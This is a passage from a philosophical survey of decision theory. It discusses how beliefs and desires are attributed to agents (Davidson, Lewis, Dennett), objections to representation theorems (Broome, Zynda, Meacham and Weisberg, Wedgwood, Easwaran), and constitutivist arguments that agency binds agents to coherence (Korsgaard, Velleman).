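One could object that this concerns only what an observer can find out, and that a creature could perhaps have thoughts no one could ever make out. Davidson answered that an attitude gets its content from its place in a pattern of attitudes. If someone professes to believe that a gun has bullets in it, but has no idea what guns or bullets do, it isn't clear what they believe. This is a good reason to think that beliefs come in connected groups, but a weaker reason to think that preferences must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. We easily understand a person who has no preference between an egg and a wedding album, even with a dollar added to one of them.

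Davidson drew no line between agents and other things. He wrote that to the extent that we fail to find a coherent pattern in others, "we simply forego the chance of treating them as persons", which suggests that the difference is one of degree. But he also held that working out what someone thinks is much the same task as working out what their words mean, except for the most primitive beliefs and desires. We can distinguish believing that one is choosing the largest apple from believing that one is choosing the best, because our language has different words for the two. So an animal without language could have, at most, a few simple attitudes.

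### Lewis and the facts about Karl

The philosopher David Lewis gave decision theory a more explicit role in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would have moved in other circumstances. The problem is to derive from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

Lewis placed several constraints on the solution. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour in the way expected utility theory describes. Under the Principle of Charity, they should be roughly the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. Other constraints connect his attitudes to his language. Lewis regarded decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", rather than as a specialised science he was importing into philosophy.

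These constraints still leave too many solutions. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella whenever the sky darkens. He may believe that umbrellas keep rain off and want to stay dry. But everything he has seen and done so far also fits the belief that umbrellas have kept rain off until today and will attract it from tomorrow, combined with equally contorted desires. Lewis's remedy, as Elliott (2021) explains in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, was to limit which beliefs and desires are eligible, which excludes contorted ones from the start. Elliott argues that this remedy is still needed even given the theorems of Ramsey and Savage, which may seem to single out one set of beliefs and desires.

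In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had put the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". He came to think that what matters is the role a physical state typically plays in creatures of Karl's kind. Suppose a certain brain state usually arises in people who see dark clouds, and usually makes them take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. Then that state is the belief that it will rain, and Karl has that belief whenever he is in the state, even if in his case it makes him leave the umbrella at home.

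Lewis can therefore allow one person to be much more incoherent than Davidson can, provided that most people are not. His view still has a vague threshold, because some states must come close enough to playing the roles of belief and desire, and closer than any others do. This threshold doesn't depend on who is interpreting. If two interpretations are equally good and better than all others, it is indeterminate which is true. If a creature is the only one of its kind, there are no typical members to compare it with, so its own behaviour would have to fit these roles.

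### Dennett's stances and patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as intended, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and we expect it to act accordingly. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires.

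The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict all our movements from the positions of our particles, without supposing that we believe anything. Would we then have beliefs only to less clever observers? Dennett replied that Martians who tracked only the particles would miss what different movements have in common. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market will be about the same.

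Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more precise with pictures of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a much shorter message can describe them as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Any stray dots can be listed as exceptions, but with enough exceptions the message is no shorter than a list of all the dots. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

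Beliefs and desires can be real in this sense even if our predictions are sometimes wrong. Dennett's example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An enormous arrangement of these cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who saw it as a chess player could guess its next move in their head, while someone who saw only cells would have to calculate the states of trillions of them over hundreds of thousands of steps. Attributing to the lectern a desire to stay where it is doesn't make prediction any easier, because "it will stay put" is already as short as a description can be.

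Dennett held that as a thermostat is gradually improved, there is "no magic moment" when it starts to represent the world. Agency in his sense therefore comes in degrees, and computer scientists have since tried to measure it. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success is an objective matter.

### Eight choices by a jackdaw

Suppose a researcher puts a worm in one dish and a seed in another while a jackdaw watches. She then closes both dishes and lets the jackdaw open one.

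| Trial | Worm goes in | Dish she is last seen to touch | Other circumstances | Dish the jackdaw opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | | Left |
| 2 | Right | Right | | Right |
| 3 | Left | Left | | Left |
| 4 | Right | Left | | Right |
| 5 | Left | Right | | Left |
| 6 | Right | Left | | Left |
| 7 | Left | Right | She swaps the worm and the seed behind a screen | Left |
| 8 | Right | Left | The jackdaw has just eaten its fill of worms | Left |

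On one interpretation, the jackdaw prefers worms to seeds unless it has just had plenty of worms, and believes that the worm is where it saw her put it. On a rival interpretation, it wants whichever dish it last saw her touch. After three trials, the two interpretations have been correct equally often. After eight, the worm interpretation has been correct on every trial except the sixth, and the touch interpretation has been correct on five, compared with about four for guessing.

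Someone could make the touch interpretation fit every choice by adding that the jackdaw had a different desire in trials 4, 5 and 7. The jackdaw would then be perfectly coherent. But each failure would need its own exception, so the interpretation would lose whatever simplicity it had, and nobody could predict the next exception. The worm interpretation is better, even though it implies that the jackdaw made a slip in trial 6. It explains nearly all the choices with a few attitudes that make sense for a hungry bird that can't see through a screen. So interpretivists don't simply look for the interpretation that makes behaviour most coherent.

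The record doesn't prove that the jackdaw is an agent, because a simple mechanism could produce the same choices. The mechanism might send the bird to wherever a worm was last visible, unless the bird's stomach is full. By the test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, we would have better reason to say that the bird wants worms if it also pulled strings, dug in the soil and waited for rivals to leave in order to get them.

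Two interpretations may also do about equally well however long the record gets. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour much better than chance, but they make mistakes on different occasions, and what one treats as part of the pattern the other treats as noise. Brown may predict that she will kill herself when Jones does not. Dennett argued that there might be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, even if Brown's prediction comes true, because Jones may do better elsewhere. Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett thought this comparison too reassuring, because two temperature scales never lead to different forecasts. The choice of interpreter can therefore matter on Dennett's view, but only when the rivals predict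 about equally well.

### People who break the axioms in predictable ways

In *Decision Theory*, Buchak sets out a difficulty for interpretivists. If we can understand people only as maximising expected utility, we cannot understand anyone who fails to do so. Yet we do understand people, even though they seem to fail to maximise expected utility.

Some of the failures are systematic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease threatens 600 lives. Buchak (2009) reports, in a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, that most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 deaths for certain and a one-in-three chance of no deaths, most people prefer the gamble.

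Davidson discussed another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. Nearly everyone preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000, but also preferred a 10% chance of $1,000 to a 20% chance of $400. As with the Allais choices, no utilities for the sums of money fit both preferences. Tversky pointed out that they do fit if we describe the bad outcome of the first gamble as "nothing, after turning down a certain $400". With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, we can make any choices fit. Davidson concluded that we don't have a clear idea of what would show decision theory to be false. That gives some support to treating the theory as a framework for interpretation, but if any choices can be made to fit the framework, fitting it is no more a sign of agency in a person than in a rock.

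A better reply is that we can detect these failures only because the people involved are coherent in most other ways. To count the disease answers as inconsistent, we have to assume that people understood the question, believed they were choosing between the options described, and preferred fewer deaths. Buchak develops this reply by asking which fully coherent set of preferences is closest to the person's own. If someone gets up at seven to run on most days but sometimes sleeps through the alarm, we can attribute to them a preference for exercising in the morning and treat the lapses as failures to act on it. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, similarly proposes that social scientists translating another people's language need charity to construct a first rough translation, but can attribute irrational beliefs later.

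This works well for lapses, but less well for the disease case. Oversleeping is like the stray dots in Dennett's pictures, whereas the effect of wording is regular enough to predict. A description that includes this effect would predict people's choices better than one that treats people as rational and dismisses the rest as noise. Psychologists and economists who mainly want to predict choices have largely given up expected utility for this reason. Buchak accepts that such findings could undermine the interpretive project if they showed that people have no stable beliefs and desires apart from the way a choice is presented. The disease answers do not show this, because although they leave it unclear how people weigh a certain rescue against a gamble, it is still clear that people want the 600 to live.

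### How much incoherence is too much?

None of these philosophers gives a figure for how much coherence is required. Buchak holds that a person is unintelligible, and is not acting intentionally, when no coherent set of preferences is close to their own. But she notes that "close" could mean differing from as few of the person's actual preferences as possible, preserving the values they would endorse when thinking clearly, or fitting best with other evidence, such as what they say.

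If we count only Mr. S.'s preferences among the three posts, the three ways of breaking the circle give rankings equally close to his actual preferences. So there may be no fact about which post he ranks first. But we still know that he likes money and rank, and we can explain each of his choices. His incoherence is confined to one part of his life, and he remains an agent.

Suppose someone chooses between every two options as if by tossing a coin. For any three options, there are eight patterns of choice and two of them are circular, so on average a quarter of the triples will form circles. With many options, a great many rankings would fit these choices about equally badly, and none would help us predict the next choice. If everything the person did were like this, Davidson and Dennett would have no beliefs or desires to attribute. Lewis might still attribute some, if the person's brain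 states were of kinds that play the roles of beliefs and desires in other people.

Producing few circles isn't enough to make something an agent either. A machine that ranks mountains by height will never produce one. Interpretivists also require that describing the thing in terms of beliefs and desires helps explain or predict its behavior, as it does for the jackdaw but not for the lectern.

### From assessing agents to understanding them

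Buchak distinguishes a normative and an interpretive use of decision theory. In the normative use, we know or assume what someone prefers and ask whether those preferences are rational. In the interpretive use, we assume that the person is roughly rational and ask what they believe and desire. Ramsey had already used the theory interpretively to measure belief. Davidson and Lewis made it part of an account of what beliefs and desires are.

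The two uses seem to conflict, because we can't criticise people for incoherence if we have assumed that they are coherent. Buchak answers that interpretation requires only approximate rationality, while the norm requires all of a person's preferences to be coherent. She adds that we need interpretation to make criticism useful. Suppose a buyer would pay an extra $200 for a car with a radio, but would not pay $200 to have a radio installed in a car without one. The axioms imply only that something has to change. If the rest of his choices suggest that he values $200 more than a radio, we can add that he could either decline to pay extra for the car with the radio or come to value a radio more than $200.

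But in the disease case, we have to count "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" as the same outcome to criticise people's answers, and we may have to count them as two outcomes to explain those answers, since people respond to them differently. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues from conflicts like this that no single version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain choices at once, and that decision theory therefore can't do any of these jobs. Buchak finds the first claim mostly convincing but not the second, because we may be able to use different versions for different jobs.

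## 1990 to 2014: doubts about what a representation shows

Interpretivists look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what someone does, and Savage's theorem seems to specify these exactly when a person's preferences satisfy its axioms. Philosophers have raised two technical problems with using the theorem this way. First, whether the preferences satisfy the axioms depends on how finely we distinguish the outcomes. Second, preferences that satisfy the axioms also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability, if we assume the person chooses by a different rule.

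### Maurice's holidays

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome described a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. His preferences seem to run in a circle, like Mr. S.'s.

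Maurice can deny this. Staying at home is cowardly only when he is turning down the mountains, so he can count "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" as different outcomes. His ranking from best to worst is then home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering, which utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit.

This is often a fair defence. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who prefers a large apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but who takes the small apple when choosing between the two apples. These choices make sense because the guest also wants to leave the large apple for someone else.

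But Mr. S. can defend himself in the same way. There are six outcomes of the form "this post, when that one was the alternative", and each appears in only one of his three choices. If we give utility 1 to each outcome he picks and 0 to each he rejects, he maximises utility every time. His preferences don't violate transitivity, because it applies only when two preferences share an outcome, and no two of his do. He can even deny that the department head's trades left him worse off. He ends up with his original post and $75 less, but he can say that holding the post after three swaps is a different outcome from never having swapped, and that he prefers it by more than $75.

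James Dreier showed in 1996 that if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, the axioms allow any pattern of choice. Rohin Shah later made a similar point about AI systems, taking whole histories as outcomes. If we have to distinguish outcomes this way to fit a utility function to Mr. S.'s choices, we learn nothing more about him from the function than we knew from the list of choices.

Very fine descriptions of outcomes also undermine the theorems. The proofs require that the same outcome can be a prize in any lottery, but "the full professorship, when the associate post was the only alternative" can't be a prize in a lottery when the alternative is a third post. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, concludes that if we build the alternatives into every outcome, the set of lotteries the theorem needs does not exist. We can still write down numbers that fit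 Mr. S.'s three choices, but we can't use the theorem to measure how much he wants each post.

### Which differences may matter?

Broome's remedy was to add what he called rational requirements of indifference. We may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between outcomes whose differences are too trivial to justify a preference. Maurice's defence succeeds if turning down the mountains makes staying at home worse. But if it makes no difference that could matter, he must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are circular.

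This restores the force of the axioms, but someone has to judge, without help from the axioms, which differences may matter. Cowardice is a plausible candidate, but the day of the week the invitation arrived usually isn't. The Allais choices are harder to judge. If disappointment at having given up a certain prize justifies counting "nothing" as two different outcomes, as Tversky did in a similar case, people who make these choices don't violate the sure-thing principle.

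Broome used the point against a view he called moderate Humeanism, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. A requirement to be indifferent between two particular outcomes is not a requirement of coherence, because it rules out preferring one to the other whatever else the person prefers. Broome argued that moderate Humeans must either accept such requirements and give up the claim that no preference is irrational on its own, or reject them and be left with a demand for coherence that excludes nothing.

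*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, and does not determine whether that description is legitimate. So a Humean can let Maurice decide what matters to him, and then require his preferences to be consistent with that decision.

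How much this achieves depends on whether we have evidence, other than the choices we are assessing, of what matters to Maurice. Nobody can offer him a direct choice between "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering", since each depends on what else he was offered. But he may tell us that he dreads the mountaineering invitation, or we may see him avoid the friend who would make it. If he shows no sign of caring about cowardice except when someone accuses him of having circular preferences, his defence looks like an excuse. We could not reach that judgement about his psychology from his three choices and the axioms.

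### The same choices from different beliefs

If we have settled the outcomes and a person's preferences satisfy every axiom, Savage's theorem gives us one probability function. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that this function is unique only if we assume that the person maximises expected utility. The same preferences also fit other belief functions paired with other decision rules.

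We can see this in the earlier umbrella example. For a walker who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it had one of 4.

Now multiply each degree of belief by 9 and add 1. The new numbers are 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. They break the laws of probability even if we allow a scale that runs up to 10, because a certain event gets 10 while rain and no rain together get 11. But we can also change the rule. Instead of multiplying each utility by the belief and adding up the results, the walker multiplies each utility by the belief, subtracts the utility once, and then adds up:

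| | Rain (belief 6.4) | No rain (belief 4.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6.4 × 5 − 5 = 27 | 4.6 × 5 − 5 = 18 | 45 |
| Leave it at home | 6.4 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36 | 36 |

The totals are nine times the old expected utilities, and the same will be true for any other option. So we could not use the walker's choices to determine which of the two belief functions is correct.

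This walker does not fall for a Dutch book as de Finetti's bettors did, even though the walker's beliefs do not add up to 10. By the new rule, a ticket that yields 1 unit of utility if it rains is worth 6.4 − 1, or 5.4, and any sure amount is worth nine times itself, so the walker will pay a bettor at most 0.6 for the ticket. By the same reasoning, the walker will pay at most 0.4 for a ticket on no rain. These prices add up to 1, so the bettor can't guarantee a profit. A Dutch book argument about beliefs therefore needs an assumption about how beliefs set prices.

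### Being describable as a maximiser and being one

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, built a general argument on this gap. Philosophers had used the theorems both to say what degrees of belief and utilities are and to justify the norms that our degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability and that we ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argued that the theorems serve neither purpose.

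On the first, they pointed out that a theorem shows only that someone's preferences match those of a possible expected-utility maximiser. One can describe a cash machine as a tireless bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected-utility maximiser and wants to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that protects her. The theorem still assigns him the beliefs and utilities he had before the blow, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

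The objection that nobody could be in such a state adds a claim about how preferences are connected to beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg ask what could support that claim, which might be an empirical claim about people or true by definition.

As an empirical claim, it has three versions. The strongest says that people's preferences do satisfy the axioms, and that the resulting probability and utility functions describe what they believe and want. Meacham and Weisberg reply that beliefs and desires affect many things besides preferences, and that other things affect preferences. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Counting a love of bargains as part of these shoppers' utility could make them expected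 utility maximisers, but if "utility" covers every impulse and habit that influences a choice, it no longer means what people want.

On a weaker version, the theory is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg answer that psychologists have equally abstract rival theories that predict people's choices better. The weakest version is only the claim that if our preferences satisfied the axioms, the functions would describe our minds. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has studied people like that. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if we were all perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. Someone could become a perfect utilitarian in many ways, and we have no idea which way we would take.

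We could instead define "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem produces. Most people would then have neither, since their preferences violate the axioms. Anyone who had them would maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would make no sense.

These objections are strongest against the view that a person's preferences alone settle what they believe and want. Davidson and Lewis never held that view. Lewis could even accept the story in which Holmes has the brain states that make other people act like Moriarty but does not act like Moriarty himself. Lewis would deny only that everyone could be like Holmes. But he made expected utility theory the core of his account, so the evidence that other theories describe people better is a problem for him too.

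### From "can" to "ought"

The theorems may seem to offer a short proof that we ought to maximise expected utility. The proof is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and if they do, one can describe us as maximising expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg show that even if the axioms are correct, it does not follow that people ought to maximise expected utility by their own beliefs and desires. Suppose that, given what Jones believes and wants, the best thing he could do is drink the glass of aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences as a whole might still match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility. Jones would then satisfy every axiom while acting against his own beliefs and desires. The axioms require only that his preferences fit some pair of probability and utility functions. To criticise him, we need a further requirement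 that his preferences fit his actual beliefs and desires.

The proof would work if we added the premise that when a unique pair of functions represents someone's preferences as maximizing expected utility, those functions describe the person's real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise Representation Accuracy. But it is close to the weakest of the empirical claims above, so no evidence supports it. If we make the premise true by definition, nobody can break the norm.

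We don't need the theorem to conclude only that people ought to choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. Choosing this way is the same as having preferences that satisfy the axioms, and the argument's first premise was that people ought to have such preferences.

The philosopher David Christensen tried another repair. He proposed that if you are more confident of rain than of a dry day, you *ought* to prefer a prize if it rains to the same prize if it stays dry. Because this is a norm, he did not have to claim that people's beliefs always match their preferences. But the norm concerns only which of two things you think more likely. Meacham and Weisberg transform each probability $p$ below 1 into $1/(1-p) - 2$, so 0.4 becomes −1/3, 0.6 becomes 1/2 and 0.8 becomes 3. These numbers break the laws of probability but keep the same order as the probabilities, so someone who had them as degrees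 of belief could still satisfy Christensen's norm.

Zynda suggested that when several belief functions fit the same preferences, only what they have in common is real. On the usual reading, a person can think rain more likely than a dry day, but there is no fact about how much more likely they think it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that facts about how much more likely we think one thing than another explain how we behave. You would choose at once between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would probably hesitate if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. You may well rank one option above the other in both cases, so the size of the difference seems to explain why you hesitate only in the second.

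None of this shows that the two norms are false. Meacham and Weisberg would defend them the way we defend claims in ethics, by weighing reasons for and against them and comparing what the norms imply with our judgements about cases.

### Choosing between representations

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its role, meaning what usually causes it and what it causes. They can accept that several sets of beliefs and utilities fit a person's preferences, and say that the person's real beliefs and utilities are those in the best set. Elliott's argument that Lewis still needs limits on which beliefs and desires are eligible supports a similar view.

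Such limits are needed in the following case. Our walker thinks rain is 60% likely and takes the umbrella. A second walker thinks rain is only 20% likely, but cares three times as much as the first about what happens if it rains and half as much about what happens if it is dry. For the second walker, taking the umbrella is worth 15 if it rains and 2.5 if it is dry, while leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 5 if it is dry.

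- Take the umbrella: 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

The totals are the same as the first walker's, and the two walkers will agree about every other bet on the weather. So, as before, the man's umbrella could mean either that he expects rain or that he hates getting wet. Savage's theorem picks out the first walker's beliefs only because it is restricted to utility functions that give an outcome the same value whatever the weather.

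A functionalist can look at other evidence. If both walkers have just heard a reliable forecast of a 60% chance of rain, the first set of beliefs fits better, because forecasts normally shape what people expect. This reply assumes, without support from the theorems, that we have a standard for the best representation beyond fit with preferences, and that this standard usually singles out one representation.

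Zynda's two belief functions may measure the same beliefs on different scales, in which case they are not rivals. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on Elliott's website, compares them with two scales for length. On the usual scale we add lengths, so a 2-metre plank and a 3-metre plank laid end to end measure 5 metres. We could instead record each length as a power of ten and multiply, so that the planks measure 100 and 1,000 separately and 100,000 together. Laws of physics that involve length would then be written differently, but the planks would be the same. Likewise, 0.6 and 6.4 may be the same degree of belief on two scales, each with its own matching rule of choice.

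The draft proposes a test for when two theories describe the same psychology. One fixed rule must convert every belief function, and another every utility function, so that applying both never changes which preferences the theory predicts. Each rule must always convert a given number to the same new number. Zynda's example passes because 0.6 always becomes 6.4 and the utilities stay the same. The two walkers fail because a utility of 5 becomes 15 in the rain and 2.5 in the dry, so by this test they differ in what they believe and want.

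This answer also lets us keep facts about *how much* more likely someone thinks rain is, because a change of scale can preserve more than the order of the numbers. But it assumes that degrees of belief and utilities are real psychological quantities that help cause preferences. We can use it to judge when two descriptions of such quantities agree, but it gives no reason to think that a chess program or a thermostat has them.

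### What are preferences?

The theorems also assume that we know what a preference is. Wedgwood doubts that any ordinary notion of preference can support the view that rational people maximise expected utility, where utility just measures how strongly they prefer things. He considers three possible meanings of "preferring".

If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, a rational person's preferences may not form a single ranking, because people often have mixed feelings and that isn't irrational. For example, you can enjoy someone's company because he is witty and also dislike it because he is heartless.

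Preferring one option to another might mean choosing it over the other. Wedgwood borrows Broome's example of someone deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church, who regards both as eligible when they are the only options. If a third option is added, the same army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no longer eligible, because the better-paid one beats it, but the church still is. So on this definition the person now prefers the church to the original army career, and did not before. No fixed utilities for the two careers can produce both results. Someone could reply that only choices between two options should count as preferences. That removes the conflict, but it leaves a preferential gap between the army and the church, so no single utility function would describe this person.

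Finally, preferring an option might mean judging it better. But you might be 51% confident that a new job is slightly better than your present one, and 49% confident that it is disastrously worse. You would then think the new job more likely than not to be better, but you would be wise to stay where you are, because you should be guided by how good you expect each job to be on average. We could define preference as ranking options by this expected goodness, and your preferences would then satisfy the coherence axioms automatically if your beliefs obeyed the laws of probability. But Wedgwood argues that your beliefs about what is good would then determine what you should choose, and that utility as a measure of preference would be redundant.

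He adds that the theorems require a complete ranking of infinitely many options, which no human could have. Defenders usually answer that it is enough if a person's actual preferences could be extended to such a ranking without incoherence. But there may be many ways to extend them, each with its own utility function. If utility is only a summary of preferences, there would then be no fact about which function is the person's.

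Wedgwood assumes that rationality concerns mental states that people really have, of the kinds we talk about in everyday life. He therefore sets aside interpretivism, which he takes to show only that people behave as if they had certain preferences. Dennett would not accept this contrast between having preferences and behaving as if one had them, since he thought having a belief or desire is just a matter of one's behavior fitting the right pattern well enough.

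### Starting from beliefs and values

If we can't derive beliefs and utilities from preferences, we could try the reverse. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes as given how likely an agent thinks each state is, how good each outcome is for the agent, and how large the differences between outcomes are. The theory then builds up the preferences that the agent ought to have, using three principles:

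- If one option has a better outcome than another in every state, you ought to prefer it.
- You ought to be indifferent to swapping the outcomes of two equally likely states.
- You ought to be indifferent to making the outcome better by some amount in one state and worse by the same amount in another, if the two states are equally likely.

We can apply these principles to the umbrella. Suppose there are ten equally likely cases, six rainy and four dry. Leaving the umbrella at home gives 0 in each rainy case and 10 in each dry one. If we take 6 from each dry case and add 4 to each rainy one, we move 24 units between equally likely cases, so by the third principle the walker should be indifferent to the change. Leaving the umbrella is therefore as good as an option that gives 4 in all ten cases. Taking it gives 5 in all ten, so by the first principle the walker ought to take it. We reached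 the expected utilities, 5 and 4, without asking what the walker prefers.

This avoids the problem with Jones and his whisky, because the norm concerns his own beliefs and values from the start. It also covers only what someone ought to prefer if they consider a pair of options, so it doesn't require anyone to have infinitely many preferences.

Easwaran's approach also settles some choices that expected utility theory can't. In the St. Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and receive 2 units of utility if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Suppose a second game gives you one unit more in every case. Both games have infinite expected utility, but the second is better however the coin lands, so by Easwaran's first principle we should prefer it.

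Easwaran acknowledges that the assumptions are about as strong as those of the classical theory. Someone who makes the Allais choices will probably reject the third principle, because they think a loss in the worst case matters more than an equal gain in a better one. Easwaran sees an advantage in being able to replace this principle and keep the rest, whereas a representation theorem would require starting again from new axioms.

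The theory also needs the agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. Easwaran supports this with arguments by James Joyce and others that beliefs which break those laws are needlessly far from the truth. The differences in value have no such support. Easwaran leaves open what in an agent's psychology makes one outcome better than another by a particular amount, and allows that the answer may eventually lead back to preferences and a representation theorem.

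## From the 1990s: does being an agent bind one to be coherent?

The representation theorems do not show that Mr. S. ought to make his preferences coherent. Davidson's point that we can't interpret someone who is too inconsistent doesn't show it either, because we interpret Mr. S. without much trouble. Since the 1990s several philosophers have tried to derive this "ought" from agency itself. According to constitutivism, some norms bind agents because being subject to them is part of what it is to be an agent. If norms of coherence are among them, they bind Mr. S. even if he doesn't care about coherence.

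Most of the arguments concern morality, or taking the means to one's ends. We therefore have to work out what they imply about preferences.

### The argument in outline

1. Part of what it is to be an agent is to be subject to certain norms.
2. You are an agent, and you can't help being one.
3. So these norms bind you, whatever you happen to want.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, contrasts the norms of agency with the rules of chess. The rules of chess bind you only if you have a good enough reason to play, and you can always stop playing. If you can't stop being an agent, you can't escape the norms of agency that way.

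"Bind" is ambiguous here. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, distinguishes whether a norm applies to someone from whether it has authority over them. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that etiquette applies even to people who don't care about it. A guest who eats peas off his knife is rude even if he doesn't care about etiquette, but he may have no reason to stop unless something other than etiquette gives him one. Likewise, even if Mr. S. is incoherent by a standard that applies to every agent, it may still be an open question whether he has to do anything about it.

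### Korsgaard and Velleman

In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Christine Korsgaard, the best-known constitutivist, distinguishes willing an end from merely wanting it. You can want to be in Rome by the weekend and do nothing about it. To will it is to set yourself to bring it about, which involves taking the means, such as buying a ticket. Kant called the principle of taking the means to your ends the hypothetical imperative. Korsgaard thinks this principle both describes what we do when we will something and guides us while we do it. She compares it to the rules of English grammar, which describe and guide how people speak English.

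Her book *Self-Constitution* (2009) adds that the cause of an action must be you, and not just some impulse in you, as Pauer-Studer (2017) explains in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*. Suppose you want to spend the day at the beach but have promised to help a neighbour paint his house. Korsgaard thinks the choice is yours only if you act on a principle that would hold in other cases too. She concludes that agents must act on principles they could will as laws for everyone, which is Kant's categorical imperative. Choosing this way turns a collection of impulses into a single agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. She also thinks the two imperatives depend on each other. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless something also requires us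 to have certain ends.

David Velleman holds that the aim of action is self-understanding. When we act, we are trying to do something that makes sense to us. If a woman thinks of herself as a loyal friend and has promised to visit at three, it makes sense to her to go. What we must do to achieve this aim depends on what counts as making sense, and Ferrero reports that Velleman allows more than one answer. One person may want her actions to fit into a story of her life, while another wants to be able to explain what causes them, and the aim of action does not settle which person is right.

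Velleman also derives means-end coherence. Leffler lists him among the philosophers who explain norms for intentions by norms for beliefs. Suppose that intending to visit a friend at three involves believing that you will be there. If you also believe that you can get there only by cab and that you will not take one, your beliefs are inconsistent.

Korsgaard's account yields a requirement to take the means to one's ends and a principle of morality. Velleman's yields requirements to do what one can make sense of and to make one's plans and beliefs fit together. None of these requirements determines how someone should rank three university posts.

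### Can an agent break the norm?

A woman with a bad tooth says she intends to see a dentist. She knows she has to phone for an appointment, but she doesn't phone. If taking the means is part of willing an end, it seems that she never really willed to see the dentist, and so she hasn't violated the hypothetical imperative. By the same reasoning, nobody could violate it, and a norm that nobody can violate can't guide anyone. Philosophers call this the problem of bad action, and Leffler notes that Kolodny and Wedgwood, among others, treat it as the main problem for constitutivism about rationality.

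Korsgaard herself insists that a norm must be breakable, and uses the point against other views. If a man adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, he has made a factual mistake, but he isn't irrational. Some economists and philosophers treat every apparent failure to pursue our own good as a mistake of this kind. Korsgaard objects that "you ought to see a dentist" would then only predict what you would do if you knew the facts, much as "he ought to be home by now" predicts where someone is. We may also be able to predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, but reason doesn't require them to do so.

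Her own solution is that agency comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one, because it gives poor shelter. Korsgaard holds that a bad action is likewise still an action, but one that does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. Pauer-Studer objects that people often plan evil deeds carefully and carry them out with great self-control, and such people seem as unified as anyone. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also argues that Korsgaard's account fails to accommodate evil.

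This objection is less damaging if we care only about coherence. A coherent villain is not a counterexample to the claim that coherence unifies an agent. Someone who undoes in the afternoon what he did in the morning does seem divided in a way that a careful poisoner does not.

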